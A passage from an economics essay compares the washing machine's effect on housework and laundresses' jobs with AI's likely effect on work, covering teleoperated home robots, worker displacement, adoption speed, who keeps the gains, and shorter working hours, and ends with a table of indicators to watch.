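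For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time spent on each of 17 household tasks machines could take over. The experts answered separately between September 2020 and June 2021, and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' answers and reasons. On average, they thought machines could take over 27 percent of the time within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year average was highest for grocery shopping (59 percent) and lowest for the physical care of children (21 percent). Individual experts' ten-year averages ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

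The five years have passed, and Americans do about as much home production as they did in 2005. That doesn't refute the panel, which forecast what machines could do, not what households would buy. But for physical chores such as laundry, the panel seems to have expected automation too soon.

A 39 percent cut in housework would save more time than the washing machine did, although The NESS's blog post *The Future of (Unpaid) Work* (2023) calls it a small effect by comparison. Electric equipment cut Mrs Verett's laundry time by 72 percent, but laundry was only one chore, so she saved six hours. Cutting a 52-hour week of housework by 39 percent would save about 20 hours.

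Some of the same researchers reached a higher figure in a separate calculation. In *The future of unpaid work*, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023) matched 19 household tasks to similar paid occupations and used published estimates of how likely machines were to take over those occupations. They concluded that automation could save 50 to 60 percent of the time people spend on unpaid work in Britain and Japan. A British woman aged 20 to 59 could save up to three hours on a weekday, and a British man an hour and a half. Up to 5.8 percent of British women and 9.3 percent of Japanese women could then take paid jobs.

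These figures are best read as upper limits. The calculation counts a 50 percent chance that a machine can do all of a cook's job as a saving of half the time spent cooking. It also assumes that households would want no more cooked meals or clean rooms than before, an assumption that failed for the washing machine.

NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot made by 1X, shows how far household robots had come by late 2026. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, the company planned to deliver the first units to private customers by the end of the year. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praises its touch-sensitive hands but writes that it still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. According to The Robot Report, owners can book a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through any chore it doesn't know, which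 also helps to train it. In October, an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), described NEO as working under the control of an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

A remote operator who folds a customer's shirts through a robot does the work of a domestic servant. The family saves time, as families with maids did, but someone still spends time folding the shirts. The human share of the work falls only when the robot can do the chore alone.

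Price may be a smaller obstacle. The BEA values housework at $12.02 an hour, so a $20,000 robot costs as much as about 1,660 hours of it. The average American man and woman together spend about 18 hours a week on cooking, cleaning and laundry. Leaving out repairs, electricity and the operator's fees, a robot that did all of that work would pay for itself in under two years, and one that did a quarter of it would take about seven.

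Progress has also surprised people who build robots. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, and Holson changed his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He still expects a long delay between a demonstration and a product, because the same robot might fail with a different table or sock. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, adds that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, and that no robot is available to the public the way ChatGPT is.

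### Will the displaced find other work?

Washing machines did not affect typists' jobs. A woman who stopped washing clothes for a living could look for work in factories, shops and offices, if they would hire her. After AT&T automated its exchanges, young women found other jobs.

Optimists expect something similar this time. *The jobless AI future is still a long way off*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that technology has not ended the need for workers before and probably won't within any period that matters to today's workers. Econlib argues that there will always be more work to do because people's wants have no limit. But people may not be the cheapest way to do that work. The other jobs open to servants were ones that no machine could yet do, and unlimited wants would not have helped the women if machines had already been typing the letters and running the shops.

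Econlib also compares a textile worker's average pay in 1800, about £4,767 a year in today's money, with £29,000 for a skilled textile worker now. The average leaves out the weavers who lost their jobs, so we can learn little about them from this comparison. A reader replied that waiters' pay has risen too, although a waiter serves about as many tables as he did a century ago.

AI reaches far more kinds of work than appliances did. Bick and colleagues found that AI use is highest in management, business, finance and computing, where many office workers might otherwise look for their next job. Clerical workers use AI less than the technology would allow, perhaps because of privacy rules and limited computer skills, so their jobs may be safe only until employers remove those obstacles. AI has reached personal services and manual work least.

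Child care, home health care and similar services are a growing share of American employment, so people who lose office jobs could move into this work, reversing the move that servants made in the 1940s. Hertog and colleagues cite Krenz and Strulik's argument that this has begun, because technology has widened the pay gap and well-paid professionals can afford to hire others to do their housework. This argument fits Stigler's view that families employ more servants where incomes are more unequal.

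An office worker who becomes a home health aide has found other work, so the premise would hold, but she may well earn less. People who ask whether AI will destroy jobs could mean the share of people in work, the hours they work or what they earn, and Chandar separates these questions in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. He worked on the payroll study of young workers, and he predicts that AI will reduce the share of people of prime working age who have or want jobs. Pay could fall even if he is wrong about that.

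### Is the change slow enough?

Hertog and colleagues date the electric washing machine to 1904 and write that such appliances were in almost all British and Japanese homes by the late 1970s. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within four years more than a fifth of workers in most American occupations were using generative AI.

An occupation that declines slowly can shrink through retirement. If a career lasts 40 years and workers are spread evenly across ages, 2.5 percent of them retire each year. The number of American laundresses fell by about 3 percent a year between 1910 and 1940, so most of the decline could have happened without anyone losing a job, if nobody replaced the women who retired. If AI cut an occupation by 10 percent a year, the occupation would halve in under seven years, and retirement would account for only a quarter of the loss.

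Fast adoption by workers doesn't force employers to cut jobs quickly. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used generative AI even by May 2026, and Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had cut no more young staff than other workplaces by the end of 2024. Employers take years to reorganize work around a new tool. But they may not spread job cuts evenly over those years, since companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions.

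Gradual change is less help to people looking for their first job, the group that has lost ground in the payroll records. They have to choose an occupation while the tools are changing faster than they can train. When someone began a two-year course in December 2024, an AI agent could handle a 40-minute programming task. By the time they were a little over halfway through, one could handle a 12-hour task.

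### Who owns the machine

A family that bought a washing machine kept the time it saved, and the manufacturer could not later raise the price or take the machine back. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The New Domestic Revolution*, Madsen Pirie of the free-market think tank expects AI's gains to reach users in the same way. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only 2 or 3 percent of the value they create. Pirie argues that if one firm automates and tries to keep the savings as profit, a rival will automate too and undercut it.

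The argument is persuasive about customers but weaker about workers, because everyone gets cheaper goods while only a few people lose their wages. The winner of the 1913 sales contest saved $63 in wages, which his servants and washerwomen lost. If AI cut the price of everything by 20 percent, a worker whose pay fell by 20 percent would be no worse off, but a worker who lost her job would need another source of income to benefit from the lower prices.

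Most people who use AI rent it. A chatbot company can change the model or the price every month, though competition limits how far it can go. At work, the employer usually chooses the tool and decides how to use the time it saves, as the owner of a power laundry did.

### The same arithmetic as a catastrophe or a holiday

Pirie uses the washing machine to predict that AI will free nearly everyone from drudgery, while Frey uses it to predict that AI will create a lot of unpaid work. Pirie starts from the fall in time per task and the women who later took paid jobs, and Frey starts from the laundresses who washed clothes for pay. Pirie credits the machines with more than the evidence supports, since appliances explain only part of the rise in married women's employment, and households spent much of the saved time on other housework.

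In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok compares an economy with 40 percent unemployment to one with a three-day week. Total hours are the same whether 60 percent of people work five days or everyone works three. The first sounds like a catastrophe and the second like a wonderful future, but he concludes that they differ mostly in distribution. He told Fortune (*You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong*, 2026) that less work could also mean a longer childhood, a longer retirement or more holidays.

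Someone who goes from working five days a week to three at the same hourly pay loses 40 percent of her income. To make up the loss, her hourly pay has to rise by two-thirds. Even if AI raises her productivity by that much, she keeps her income only if the whole gain goes to her.

Tabarrok cites a fall of about 40 percent in annual hours per American worker after 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a rise in unemployment. But average paid hours among all Americans aged 25 to 54, with and without jobs, were slightly higher in 2005 than in 1900, because women did more paid work as men did less. The twentieth century therefore does not show how a country shares out a shrinking amount of work among people of that age.

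The young and the old did give up paid work, as Tabarrok notes, and schools and pensions made that possible. AI's effects have so far also appeared among the young, but a 23-year-old who can't find a first job doesn't benefit from the extra free time unless somebody supports her.

The earlier fall in working hours was also slow, at about a third of a percent a year. The same 40 percent fall over ten years would be 5 percent a year. Tabarrok suggests that governments could declare an "AI dividend" of more holidays, which they could do quickly. The Europeans who cut their hours after 1950 show that policy can reduce working hours, but they did so over decades of steady growth.

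### When each mechanism would hold

The table lists the conditions under which each mechanism from the appliance record would also apply to AI, and what to measure to find out whether it does.

| Mechanism | Holds for AI if | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task falls | People use AI for most of their main tasks, and checking takes less time than doing the work | Timed tasks, including corrections, and the share of tasks where more than 70% of workers use AI |
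| Rising standards absorb the saved time | Each extra unit of output still needs human time | Human hours of review per finished product, and the share of AI's work that nobody reviews |
| Cheaper machines free time | AI replaces human hours easily, and people don't want much more output | A fall in total weekly hours in full time diaries |
| Displacement | An agent finishes the work, or customers do it themselves, and demand grows too slowly to make up for it | Falling employment and falling relative pay in the same occupation, including among experienced workers |
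| Exit | Occupations that AI does not do well offer similar or better pay and will hire the people leaving | The pay of people who leave exposed occupations, one and five years later |
| Self-service | Customers would otherwise have paid a professional, and they trust the AI's answers | Falling fees for professionals alongside more diary time on paperwork, law and health |
| Saved housework leads to paid jobs | Robots do physical chores without an operator, and employers want the people whose time they free | Robots' unaided success rates in ordinary homes, and employment among their owners compared with similar households |
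| Workers gain leisure | Workers can choose their hours, or unions and laws shorten them | Contracted weekly hours at unchanged weekly pay |
| Less drudgery in the same hours | AI takes over the tasks people dislike and leaves the ones they enjoy | The same workers' ratings of their tasks before and after they start using AI |
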